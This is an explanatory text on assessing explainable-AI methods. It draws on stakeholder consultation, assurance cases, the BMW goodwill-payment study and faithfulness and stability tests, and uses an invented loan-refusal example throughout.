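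Interviews, workshops and review panels suit different purposes when collecting stakeholders' values. Interviews give people the privacy to talk about debt or an earlier refusal. In a workshop, applicants and loan officers hear one another's reasons, which makes disagreements easier to spot, although confident speakers can dominate. A review panel meets repeatedly to comment on drafts. Its members learn enough to ask difficult questions, but that knowledge gradually makes them less like applicants reading a refusal letter for the first time.

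Interviewers can also use value scenarios, which are imagined stories about the technology in use, including misuse and long-term effects. The lender might describe a broker who collects refusal letters from hundreds of clients and sells advice on what to write on the application form. Loan officers and applicants would probably react very differently, and the lender would learn about the conflict before such a broker appeared.

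In participatory design, the people a technology will affect help design it. Aizenberg and van den Hoven recommend putting off the obvious technical solution so that other ideas can be considered. In their example, a university wants software to plan students' courses. The software might choose suitable courses, but a human adviser also draws out interests a student had not considered and gives support when the student is anxious. Refused applicants might similarly say that they want to speak to someone who can look at their case again, which a survey about the wording of letters would not reveal.

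### Linking values to criteria

*Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) provides a starting list of eleven values, drawn from documents on AI ethics, and a way to look for conflicts among them. The framework arranges the values in a circle, following Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory of basic human values. Neighbouring values share a motivation, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Privacy, security and performance lie opposite transparency and explainability. Respect for the public interest, fairness and non-discrimination lie opposite contestability, human control and human agency.

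Yurrita and colleagues break each value down into criteria and then into "manifestations", which are things an assessor can look for, such as measurements, working practices or documents. For example, one criterion for contestability is that people can argue against a decision. The manifestations in their appendix include information about who may contest a decision and how the review works, and a way to ask questions and record disagreement.

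Yurrita and colleagues' main example is an imaginary team building a system to accept or refuse life insurance applications. The team wants to promote both explainability and privacy, but some methods explain a decision by comparing the applicant with people in the training data, which could expose those people's medical records. Because the two values lie on opposite sides of the circle of values, the team has a reason to look for such a conflict early. Yurrita and colleagues would then have the team discuss it with auditors, medical and insurance experts, and the people whose applications the system decides.

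The circle is less useful for writing requirements. Its only manifestations of explainability are a model that is interpretable by design and a model that comes with post hoc explanations, so a lender could satisfy the second with letters that confuse everyone. Yurrita and colleagues also choose not to set thresholds for their fairness measurements, because what counts as good enough depends on the application. They acknowledge that other values could be added and that their framework still needs testing in different contexts. A lender could use the circle to check for overlooked values or conflicts, but would have to write its own norms and choose its own thresholds.

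### Who gets left out

Whoever draws up the list of stakeholders influences the requirements and thresholds that result. Aizenberg and van den Hoven leave open who should do this and how to tell whether the stakeholders agree. The invented lender can most easily recruit its current borrowers, all of whom it approved. It has less contact with the people it refused and none with those who never applied because they expected a refusal. People who read slowly, speak another language at home or cannot take an afternoon off work are also less likely to attend a workshop, though they may most need a clear letter. Reaching all these people costs more, but if the lender sets and tests a threshold without them, meeting it is little evidence that the letter works for them.

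Stakeholders can also attend and still have no influence. A loan officer may keep quiet about a flaw in the model when the manager who bought it is in the room. Aizenberg and van den Hoven advise designers to treat silence as a cue to pause and check that everyone can still express their views.

Participation is only a formality when nothing the participants say could change the outcome. Suppose the lender shows applicants two letters that both leave out income and asks which layout they prefer. It can then report that it consulted applicants, although it never asked them about the omission that matters. An assessor can check whether the lender held its workshops before it settled the design, and whether it recorded what participants asked for, what it changed and why it rejected the rest. The record matters because, as Kasirzadeh observes, designers typically have far more power over a system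 than the people it affects.

The assessor can also ask whether the participants could have persuaded the lender not to use the model. Aizenberg and van den Hoven expect that stakeholders will sometimes find every proposed design unacceptable, and warn against assuming that some form of AI must be the answer.

### When stakeholders want different things

Stakeholders can still disagree after a good consultation. Suppose the invented lender has drafted two refusal letters, one listing SHAP attributions and the other giving a counterfactual. The lender scores both from 0 to 1 on faithfulness, comprehension and protection against gaming. The faithfulness score comes from computed tests against the model, and the comprehension score from a quiz for test applicants. Gaming means changing an application to get a better score from the model without becoming more likely to repay, for instance by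 overstating income. To measure protection against it, staff read the letters and try to get doctored applications approved.

| Invented scores | Faithfulness | Comprehension | Protection against gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Counterfactual | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.40 |

The applicants care most about comprehension, while the lender cares most about gaming. Each side assigns weights to the criteria that add up to 1. With the applicants' weights, the counterfactual's score is 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.79.

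| Invented weights (faithfulness, comprehension, protection) | Attribution | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Lender (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Average of the two (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The applicants prefer the counterfactual and the lender prefers the attribution. Averaging their weights narrowly favours the attribution, but this result is fragile. If the counterfactual had scored 0.50 on protection instead of 0.40, its overall score would have been 0.73, against 0.72 for the attribution. Treating both sides equally is also a value judgement. If the applicants' weights counted for 60% and the lender's for 40%, the counterfactual would score higher.

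Weighting also lets strengths offset weaknesses, as with the false explanation that scored 91 out of 100. The attribution ranks first partly because it protects the lender from gaming, but that does not help an applicant who cannot understand the letter. If the lender sets a comprehension threshold of 0.70, the attribution, at 0.60, fails and only the counterfactual remains.

Thresholds also have drawbacks. A letter that scores 0.69 fails while one that scores 0.70 passes, although no applicant would notice the difference. Several thresholds together can rule out every explanation. If the lender also required at least 0.50 for protection against gaming, the counterfactual would fail too, leaving no letter to send. It therefore makes sense to use thresholds only to rule out results that would be unacceptable whatever the other scores, and to use weights to choose among the explanations that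 pass.

Deciding who may set these thresholds is harder, but neither the lender nor the applicants should decide alone on a threshold that mainly protects the other. The lender benefits from a low comprehension threshold because applicants who do not understand a refusal are less likely to challenge it. Applicants have little reason to worry about gaming, although the resulting losses could raise interest rates for other borrowers.

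Without a threshold for gaming, the lender can still check payslips to catch an overstated income, but an applicant who cannot understand the letter may have no other way to learn what happened. This is a reason to insist on the comprehension threshold and be more flexible about gaming. Laws may set some minimums that neither side can waive. For other thresholds, Aizenberg and van den Hoven raise the possibility of an outside body certifying the design process, but they do not settle whether one is needed.

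### A real assessment: goodwill payments for car repairs

*Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions* (Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues, 2024) describes an assessment at the carmaker BMW, from identifying stakeholders to surveying them about the resulting explanations. BMW funded the study and employed two of its five authors. The paper states that BMW had no part in designing the study or interpreting its results.

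Carmakers sometimes contribute to repairs that the warranty does not cover, to keep customers loyal. Dealers request these goodwill contributions on their customers' behalf. A rule-based system had settled about half of 688,879 past requests, and human assessors decided the rest. BMW had developed a model that recommends a contribution between 0% and 100%, but its many decision trees are too complex for people to read. Under the plan, assessors would first reach their own decision and consult the explanation if the model disagreed. The project aimed to get staff to accept the model.

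Haas and colleagues used focus groups and their own knowledge of the business to identify six groups of stakeholders: the assessors, IT specialists, business specialists at headquarters, business specialists at national sales companies, internal auditors and managers. The list leaves out dealers and customers, even though the researchers' definition of a model's users includes people who only receive its decisions, such as loan applicants. The researchers did expect counterfactuals to appeal to dealers and customers, who could use them to get the largest possible payment. The invented lender faced a similar conflict over gaming, but here only one side took part in the surveys.

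The first survey had 36 respondents in one national market: 16 assessors, 12 technical staff, and 8 people from the business, audit and management groups. They rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation on a five-point scale. These were feature attributions and rules, each for single decisions and for the whole model, plus counterfactuals and prototypes (typical examples from the data). The median answer was "agree" for nearly every combination of group and explanation. Only attributions for single decisions had a median of "strongly agree", in every group but the assessors. The researchers chose these attributions, computed with SHAP, although the assessors, who would use them most, had given all six kinds the same median rating. Haas and colleagues suspect that many respondents did not fully understand how the methods differed.

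The model makes separate recommendations for labour and parts costs. The technical evaluation covered stability and faithfulness. To test stability, the researchers made small changes to 100 cases, such as adding a month to a car's age, and checked whether the ranking of the most important features changed.

| Cases in which the ranking changed | Labour | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Top two features | 4% | 0% |
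| Top three features | 12% | 18% |
| Top five features | 47% | 53% |

Haas and colleagues considered this stable enough because the recommendations and the top two features hardly changed. They do not mention setting a limit beforehand, so this judgement is difficult to check. The model uses 26 features, and their basic text design can list about four in favour of a payment and four against. An assessor could therefore see a noticeably different list after a trivial change to the request.

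To test faithfulness, they replaced feature values in 578 cases with random values from the data, starting with the features SHAP ranked highest. The model's error rose markedly after the first replacement and kept rising until it levelled off, as one would expect if SHAP had identified features that matter to the model.

The second survey had 23 respondents, including 11 assessors. They chose among two text designs and two charts, all based on the same attributions. About half of all respondents, and nearly two thirds of the assessors, preferred a text that sets the factors for and against a payment side by side and compares the recommendation with the dealer's request. The median respondent agreed that the explanation increased their trust in the system, that they would follow its suggestion because of the explanation, and that they could work faster with it.

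These surveys give good evidence that asking stakeholders is worthwhile. Haas and colleagues had expected staff to favour rules, which they already worked with, and managers to prefer explanations of the whole model. Both expectations were wrong, and Haas and colleagues had not foreseen the preference for text. But the surveys mostly recorded preferences, and did not establish what the explanations had to achieve for the assessors to make good decisions.

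The evidence about trust is weaker than the study's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, all stakeholders agree that the explanations "significantly increase their trust", but the significance test only compared answers between groups. The researchers did not measure trust before and after introducing the explanations, or compare staff with and without them. They also think involving staff in the design may have improved the staff's attitude to the system.

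A measured increase in trust would not have shown that the explanations were adequate either, because an explanation can persuade an assessor to follow a wrong recommendation as well as a right one. BMW needs appropriate reliance, meaning that assessors accept good recommendations and overrule bad ones. Haas and colleagues recognise the danger of over-reliance and suggest monitoring decisions for signs of it.

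The researchers could have tested for it before deployment, though not easily, because the model learned from experts' past decisions and nobody knows whether those decisions were right for the company in the long run. But BMW's business specialists write guidelines for goodwill payments, so the researchers could have included some recommendations that clearly broke those guidelines. A suitable requirement might be that assessors with explanations overrule at least 80% of these recommendations and do so more often than assessors without explanations.

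### From evidence to a release decision

Before test results can support a release decision, someone must connect them to the purpose of the explanations. Engineers in safety-critical industries do this with an assurance case. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) cites a definition of an assurance case as "a reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system will operate as intended in a defined setting. *Annexe 5*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is currently under review. It describes an assurance case as a top-level goal, such as fairness, supported by claims about properties that the system must have, arguments for those claims, and evidence for the arguments.

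Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide a template for arguing that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. Developers must argue that their method explains the right thing and is faithful enough. They must also argue that the explanations reach the right people in the right setting at the right time, in a format that suits those people.

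The table below applies the template to the invented lender's counterfactual letter. The lender has added a claim about gaming and set all the minimums before testing.

| Claim about the letter (all figures invented) | Evidence | Minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is faithful to the model | Computed tests | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Applicants understand it | Quiz for 200 test applicants | 0.70 | 0.85 |
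| Applicants can tell what would change the decision | The same 200 people each name a change | 80% | 86% |
| It arrives in time for an objection | 500 trial letters | 95% | 98% |
| It gives little help with gaming | Staff submit doctored applications | 0.50 | 0.40 |

A table like this makes gaps in the evidence easier to see. In one for the goodwill study, the row for "assessors overrule bad recommendations" would have no test result.

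A completed table can still mislead. Ward and Habli illustrate their template with a Google DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease using two neural networks. The first turns a scan into a map of the tissues in the eye, and the second turns the map into a diagnosis. Ward and Habli argue that clinicians can follow the system because they work in the same two steps. This is plausible, but both networks remain unreadable, and the evidence cited is the map and the structure of the system, not a test in which clinicians used the map to catch a wrong diagnosis. The template helps developers organise an argument, but a reviewer still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

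The reviewer should also check whether pieces of evidence share a weakness. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a 2026 paper on AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against pooling evidence without considering whether it is independent. In the invented table, the quiz and the naming test used the same 200 people. If most of them were university graduates, both results are probably too high, and the second does little to confirm the first.

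*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also recommends that an assurance case end in a limited claim stating what the system can do, under which conditions, on what evidence and assumptions, and which changes would require new tests or restrictions on use. The lender might conclude that its letters are adequate for personal loan applicants who read English, as long as it does not retrain the model. Even a well-supported claim covers only part of a release decision. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) concludes that explanation methods are valuable but not sufficient for safety assurance. The lender would likewise need separate evidence that its model is accurate and fair.

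### What to do when an explanation fails

The invented letter fails the requirement on gaming, so under its own rules the lender cannot release it as it stands. The lender could redesign the letter to mention the payment record first, because applicants can overstate their income on a form but cannot easily remove a missed payment from a credit record that the lender checks. It could also ask for payslips from anyone whose income has risen since the last application. It would then have to repeat the tests with applicants, because a letter that is harder to exploit may also be harder to understand.

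The lender could switch to a model that people can read directly. The hypothetical scorecard described earlier refuses the same people as the decision trees, so the lender would lose no accuracy. With real data, it would have to compare the models' accuracy and keep the results. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) gives a sample claim that a team found less interpretable models no more accurate than its decision tree, and adds that an auditor may want to see the figures. A readable model is a good remedy for unfaithful explanations, but it would not help much with gaming, since a published scorecard shows applicants exactly which answers earn points.

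The lender could also use the model only to approve applications automatically, and pass the rest to loan officers, who would decide and explain their decisions themselves. The officers would have to handle 5,000 of the 60,000 applications a year. The lender would no longer need to show that the letters are adequate, but it would have to check that the officers do not simply repeat the model's output.

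If none of this works, the lender should not release the system. Aizenberg and van den Hoven compare this to the certification of cars, aeroplanes and bridges, which must meet standards before people may use them. The lender can use the values hierarchy to trace a failed requirement back to the norm and the value that the system would not support.

There will also be pressure to lower the threshold, and sometimes lowering it is justified. The lender might discover, for example, that its existing identity checks would have caught most of the doctored applications, so the test exaggerated the risk. That would have been a good reason to set a lower threshold before anyone saw the score, unlike a launch date the lender has already announced. The people who agreed on the original threshold should hear the reason and decide whether to accept the change, and the lender should record both thresholds.

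## Faithfulness and stability: does the explanation match the model?

The invented lender's letter scored 0.80 for faithfulness in "computed tests", against a minimum of 0.75. The meaning of that score depends on how it was computed, because researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that can give conflicting results.

Evaluators usually can't measure how closely an explanation matches the model by comparing it directly with the model's true reasons, because they don't know those reasons. As Dembinsky and colleagues point out, people ask for explanations of complex models because they lack knowledge of the model's internal reasoning.

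Even full access to the model would not provide a single number for "the contribution of low income". The invented table of scores shows everything that the two features do, but a low income lowers the score by 0.30 for people who have missed a payment and by 0.10 for people who have not. Anyone who reduces this to a single number has to choose which comparison to make.

An easier check is whether the explanation reproduces the model's outputs, but it can mislead. Stefanowski cites experiments by Riccardo Guidotti in which explanations that did well on this check still left out relevant features or gave them the wrong weights. Most tests of faithfulness therefore change the input, the training data or the model, and measure whether the effect fits the explanation.

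### Deleting features in order of claimed importance

The faithfulness check in the BMW study was a form of deletion test, in which the tester removes features in order of claimed importance and reruns the model after each removal. If the ranking is faithful, the early removals should change the output most. An insertion test instead starts from an input with no information and adds the highest-ranked features first.

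A model needs a value for every feature, so "removing" one means replacing its value with something neutral. Suppose the invented lender replaces the removed feature with values from all applicants and averages the resulting scores. For the refused applicant, SHAP assigned −0.25 to the missed payment and −0.15 to the low income, so removing the missed payment should raise the score more than removing the low income.

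| Invented scores | At the start | After one removal | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment removed first | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Low income removed first | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The ranking passes this test and also the insertion test. In the insertion test, the score starts at 0.70 and falls to 0.50 if the tester adds the missed payment first, but only to 0.60 if the low income is added first.

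With two features, a random ranking would pass half the time. A real lender would run the test on thousands of refusals with dozens of features and compare the pass rate with that of random rankings. It would also have to use its own data, because results can vary between datasets. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports checks of SHAP and LIME on sets of models that fit the same data about equally well. Both methods violated the faithfulness requirement in 6% of cases on data about Californian house prices. On data about wine quality, SHAP violated it in 26% of cases and LIME in 20%.

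### How the reference can decide the result

The values that replace a removed feature come from a reference, also called a baseline. In the example, the reference was all applicants. Suppose the lender instead draws it from customers of a debt consolidation product, of whom five in eight have missed a payment and one in six has a low income.

| Score after removing one feature (invented) | All applicants as reference | Debt consolidation customers as reference |
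|---|---|---|
| Missed payment removed | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Low income removed | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Removing the low income now raises the score more, so the same attribution fails. The model, the applicant and the explanation are all unchanged.

The lender could make the attribution pass again by recalculating SHAP with the new reference. The low income would then receive −0.22 and the missed payment −0.12, which matches the new order of the removals. This agreement is guaranteed. Subtracting one of the SHAP formulas for two features from the other gives

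$$\phi_A-\phi_B=v(\{A\})-v(\{B\})$$

where *A* is the low income, *B* is the missed payment, and *v* is the average score with only the named feature fixed. The left side determines how SHAP ranks the features. The right side determines how the deletion test ranks them, because removing *B* leaves only *A* fixed, and the reverse. When SHAP and the test share a reference, SHAP cannot fail. The first pass therefore showed only that the software had done its arithmetic correctly. With more features the guarantee no longer holds, but the explanation and the test still draw on many of the same averages.

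Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a similar result for linear models, which add up weighted features. If the tester removes features by setting them to zero, a group of methods that includes Integrated Gradients gets the best possible deletion scores. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from the baseline to the input. If the tester adds random noise instead, saliency maps, which use only the model's sensitivity at the input, score best. A developer could therefore choose a baseline that favors a particular method. Picard and colleagues also tested more than 15 methods on an image classifier with over 2,000 photographs, and the deletion ranking changed markedly from one baseline to another.

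Insertion rankings changed much less, but this was because the insertion score mostly reflected how the model handles unfamiliar images. About 80% of the score came from images unlike anything in the model's training data, such as a few patches of a photograph on a blank background. None of the existing baselines that Picard and colleagues tried both removed the information and kept the images realistic. Filling the gap with a generated background does not solve the problem either. If a model recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generator may replace the snow with more snow, and the snow will then appear not to matter. Picard and colleagues computed a separate baseline for each model, designed to carry no information for that model. This reduced the trade-off between removing information and keeping images realistic, but did not eliminate it.

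A lender still has to choose a reference. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the choice should depend on what the explanation is for. They favour comparing a refused applicant with approved applicants close to the cut-off, because a refusal letter explains why the lender refused someone rather than approving them. They apply this argument to a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in such letters. The procedure permits a reference of this kind, but the Wells Fargo example uses a much more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every feature.

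Their advice is sensible, but a lender should use more than one profile. In the invented table, the approved applicants closest to the cut-off have a higher income and a missed payment, and score 0.60. The refused applicant differs from them only in income, so the missed payment receives an attribution of zero. If the lender instead uses approved applicants with a low income and a clean record, the entire difference in score is attributed to the missed payment. A letter based on only one of these profiles would leave out one of the two ways to get approved.

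### Retraining the model or scrambling it

Deleting a feature can produce inputs unlike those the model was trained on, so the output may change because the input is unusual, even if the feature did not matter. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester removes the highest-ranked features from both the training and test data, trains a new model, and measures how much performance drops. If the ranking is faithful, performance should drop more than it would with a random ranking.

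For tabular data, the simplest version drops a whole column. If the lender trained a new model to predict the original scores without the payment record, its typical error (root mean square) would be at least 0.12. A model trained without income instead would have an error of at least 0.08. These errors support SHAP's ranking for the refused applicant, though they measure importance across all applicants.

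However, the retrained model may work differently from the one the lender wants to explain. Suppose the data also contained a credit bureau's warning flag that appears whenever someone misses a payment. A model retrained without the payment record could use the flag and lose no accuracy, even if the original model had relied entirely on the payment record. Retraining therefore measures whether a feature carries information that the other features lack, not whether the original model relied on it. It can also take days of computing time.

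Randomisation tests check whether an explanation has any connection to the model at all. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes two, both by Julius Adebayo and colleagues. In one, the tester compares explanations of a trained network's outputs before and after replacing its learned weights with random values, often layer by layer. In the other, the tester trains a second model on the same data with the labels shuffled, and compares its explanations with those of the original. In both tests the explanations should differ greatly, because the altered model lacks what the original learned. Explanations from some well-known image methods, such as guided backpropagation, did not differ greatly.

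*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) replaced the weights in the last three layers of an image classifier with random values. Afterwards, heatmaps from a method called SplitLRP had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, while the similarity scores for ordinary saliency maps were between 0.19 and 0.42. The SplitLRP heatmaps therefore couldn't show a user what those layers had learned.

The lender's decision trees have no weights to randomise, but the lender could shuffle the records of who repaid, retrain the trees and generate new letters. If the letters still mainly cited missed payments, they would reflect the data or the software's defaults instead of the model. Failing such a test is a strong reason to reject a method, but passing is only weak evidence for it. A method that always named the least important feature would also pass, because it would give different answers for the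 retrained model.

### Comparing explanations with a known answer

A tester can also build a case with a known answer. The lender could copy its training data and add a meaningless branch code that is always 7 for people who defaulted and never 7 for anyone else. A model trained on this copy would probably learn to rely on the code, and a faithful explanation of its refusals should then rank the code first.

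The lender must first confirm that the model uses the code by changing the code on some applications and checking that the scores change. Otherwise it might fault the explanation for correctly leaving out a feature that the model ignored. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, warn that answers derived from synthetic data may not match what an imperfectly trained model has learned. Their benchmark therefore pairs most of its synthetic tables with small neural networks set up by hand, each with one known behaviour. In one network, a feature cancels the effect of another. In a second, the value zero carries meaning, as a heart rate of zero would, although some methods automatically give zeros no importance. The benchmark also exposed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements an explanation method. Errors in such a library would affect the explanations of any lender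 that uses it.

Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to real molecules in *WOMBAT*. They set the weights of 14 networks by hand so that each detects one chemical pattern, then tested each network on molecules with the pattern and more than five million without it. The networks made no mistakes, so an explanation that highlights the wrong atoms must itself be at fault. Two popular methods, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, mostly did no better than chance.

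Integrated Gradients did best, but its success depended on a detail of the networks' design. Matuszek and colleagues gave each network two versions of its final calculation, both of which classify the molecules perfectly. Integrated Gradients ranked the right atoms above all others in every test molecule for 11 of the 14 patterns with one version, but for only one pattern with the other. They caution that these failures may not occur in other kinds of network. For the same reason, a method's success on a benchmark does not show that it will work on a lender's model.

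### The synthetic framework of September 2026

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) made the broadest recent comparison of explanation methods against known answers in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. They tested nine methods on three kinds of data and defined the true importance of a part of the input as the change in the model's output when they altered that part.

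The first dataset consists of black-and-white silhouettes of artificial birds from 47 classes. The researchers could remove a beak, a wing or another part and measure the effect on the classifier. In the framework they built on, the training images include birds with missing parts, so that removing a part does not produce an image unlike the training data. They made the second dataset by converting each bird's outline into a time series. The third is a table of about four million rows with three numerical features, each with 100 steps between its lowest and highest value. Here a feature's true importance is the change in the model's output when that feature drops by one step.

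The table below gives the average similarity between some of the explanations and the true importance. A score of 1 means they are identical, and a dash means the researchers did not test the method on that kind of data.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (a saliency map) | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| LORE (based on rules) | – | – | 0.78 |
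| RISE (based on random masks) | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
| KernelSHAP (estimated SHAP values) | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently faithful across the three kinds of data. The silhouette results are the strongest evidence for this, because the researchers removed whole, meaningful parts and no method came close to the right answer. KernelSHAP's score of 0.01 on time series may be due in large part to its settings. It treated each of up to 1,251 points in time as a separate feature, and the researchers gave it a reduced reference dataset to save computing time.

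The result for tables is weaker evidence against SHAP and LIME than it looks. A gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in a feature, and the researchers defined true importance as the effect of a very small change. The winning method and the answer key are therefore nearly the same calculation, which is the same circularity as in the deletion test. KernelSHAP instead compares the input with a baseline of zero. In the loan example, taking a small amount off an income of £18,000 would not change the score at all, so under the researchers' definition income would have had nothing to do with the refusal.

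Even with the answer fixed, the ranking depends on how the researchers score the match. On the silhouettes, LIME has the lowest similarity of the six methods tested. But LIME ranks first, with 0.93, on a second measure of how well an explanation separates important regions from randomly chosen ones. The gradient scores 0.50 on that measure, no better than chance. LIME divides the image into regions first, so it rarely highlights the empty background, but it still often highlights the wrong part of the bird.

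### Measuring stability

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly or the method runs again. A common measure, maximum sensitivity, is

$$S(x)=\max_{x'\in N(x)}\lVert\phi(x')-\phi(x)\rVert$$

where *φ*(*x*) is the list of attributions for the input *x*, *N*(*x*) is a set of slightly altered copies of *x*, and the double bars give the distance between two lists. Zero means perfect stability. Average sensitivity replaces the maximum with the mean. To test repeated runs, the lender would keep the input the same and change only the random numbers that the software uses for sampling.

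In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) applied both measures, using 20 altered copies of each input, along with two measures of faithfulness and one of complexity. They used 32 datasets to test SHAP, LIME and a method that removes one feature at a time. More accurate models did not always have better explanations, and the quality of the explanations seemed to depend mainly on how complex the dataset was and how its features were distributed. A lender therefore cannot assume that its explanations are good because its model predicts well.

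Stability does not imply faithfulness. If a method returns the same attributions *c* for every input, then *φ*(*x*′) − *φ*(*x*) = *c* − *c* = 0, and *S*(*x*) is zero everywhere. For example, if the lender sent the false letter about low savings to everyone it refused, the letter would get a perfect stability score.

A faithful explanation can also be unstable. The invented model's score jumps at an income of £25,000, so for someone with a missed payment, a rise of £2 from £24,999 changes SHAP's attributions from −0.15 to +0.075 for income and from −0.25 to −0.175 for the missed payment. The distance between the two lists is 0.24, although SHAP has correctly followed the model.

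*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues that stability measures should separate weaknesses in the explanation method from those in the model, and proposes a measure that does so. The lender could roughly separate the two itself by comparing explanations only between similar applications with almost equal scores. Any large differences between those explanations would probably come from the method. The lender should separately list similar applications with very different scores, because a customer refused over a £2 difference might reasonably complain about the model.

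Researchers have also tested the stability measures. *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), which covers systems for health and well-being, reports that only the Local Lipschitz Estimate passed both of its tests. This measure divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input and takes the largest result. It would still give an enormous value for the applicant at the £25,000 limit, so passing both tests does not make it safe to use without looking at the model.

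For a letter that names two reasons, a simpler measure may be more useful. The lender could count how often a trivial change or a second run alters those reasons, much as the BMW researchers did with their rankings. It could set a limit on that count before the test.

### Whether measures of faithfulness agree

Shanklin and colleagues compared eight measures of faithfulness and sorted them into three groups according to what they take an explanation to claim.

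Dependence measures, such as comprehensiveness, test whether the output changes when the tester removes the reasons the explanation names. Measures of retained support, such as sufficiency, test whether those reasons alone are enough to produce the output. Suppose the lender's letter names only the missed payment, with all applicants as the reference. Removing the missed payment raises the score to 0.60, enough for approval, so the refusal did depend on it and the letter does well on comprehensiveness. Keeping the missed payment and removing the low income gives 0.50, just enough for approval, so the missed payment was not sufficient for a refusal and the letter does badly on sufficiency.

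Correspondence measures check whether the attributions predict the size of the changes. SHAP's numbers predict that the score will rise by 0.25 without the missed payment, by 0.15 without the low income and by 0.40 without either. The actual rises are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.40. Infidelity, a widely used measure, is the average squared error, which here is

$$\frac{0.05^2+0.05^2+0^2}{3}\approx0.0017$$

An alternative attribution of −0.30 and −0.20 would predict both single removals exactly but overstate the combined effect by 0.10, for an infidelity of about 0.0033. SHAP has lower infidelity than this alternative if the tester weights the three removals equally. If the tester only removes one feature at a time, the alternative has zero infidelity and scores better than SHAP.

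Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank two explanations in the opposite order to the others. In their view, this does not make any of the measures defective. An attribution or a list of reasons does not specify exactly what it implies about the model, so each measure assumes a different interpretation, and the tester has to justify the choice of measure.

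They give another lending example, in which a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk, but neither adds anything alone. Past late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley formula splits the joint effect equally, giving the first two factors 2 points each, so a letter with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would have removed 4 points, more than correcting either reason in the letter. If the lender's record of credit use was wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it. Ranking reasons by the effect of changing them one at a time would fix this case but fail in others. If a penalty applies when either of two problems is present, an applicant with both gains nothing by fixing only one, so that ranking would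 list neither.

Other researchers are more critical of the measures. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite four studies of evaluation measures and report that all four found many popular ones unreliable or unstable. One of the four, *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024), tested four measures on decision trees, where the researchers could read the true explanation from the tree itself. The health framework rejects all existing measures of faithfulness for post hoc explanations as unsuitable for real applications, because nobody has validated them. That is hard to follow in practice, because a lender that ran no such test could not tell a true letter from the false one about savings.

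These criticisms are compatible with Shanklin and colleagues' view, because a measure can suit the explanation's claim and still give erratic results. A tester can check for this directly. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, introduces disturbances and checks, among other things, whether a measure keeps ranking explanation methods in the same order. A measure that does so could still be wrong for the purpose.

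*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes a standard form for reporting on a measure. Part of the form states which property takes priority for the intended use when measures diverge, and why. The invented lender could fill this in before testing. Its applicants want to know what would have changed the decision, so the letter should pass or fail on a dependence measure. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution rests on assumptions, such as the reference and the meaning of a missing feature, and that researchers should report these with their results. Without this information, nobody could interpret the lender's faithfulness score of 0.80.

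### Validating the parts separately

If an explanation fails one of these tests, the lender still has to find the cause. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, observe that researchers usually evaluate an explanation system as a whole, although it has separate parts. LIME, for example, has one part that represents the input in simplified features, another that samples similar cases and a third that generates the explanation from them. A further part presents the result to a person. Sokol and Vogt propose testing each part separately, using computation for the algorithms and studies with people for the presentation.

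They compare this to software testing, in which engineers test single components, then groups of them, then the whole system, and finally whether it meets its users' needs. The invented lender could first run its SHAP software on the two-feature table, where the exact answers are −0.15 and −0.25, and then feed known attributions into the program that writes the letters. A program that picked the largest numbers without regard to their sign might write that a long employment history had counted against an applicant when it had helped. A test of the SHAP software alone would miss this fault, and people reading the letter might find it clear.

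Testing the algorithm separately also keeps its errors from distorting studies with people. Sokol and Vogt warn that an incorrect explanation can do harm if it works well on people, and that a correct explanation is wasted effort if people don't understand it. Tests with people are needed to find out whether a faithful explanation helps anyone.

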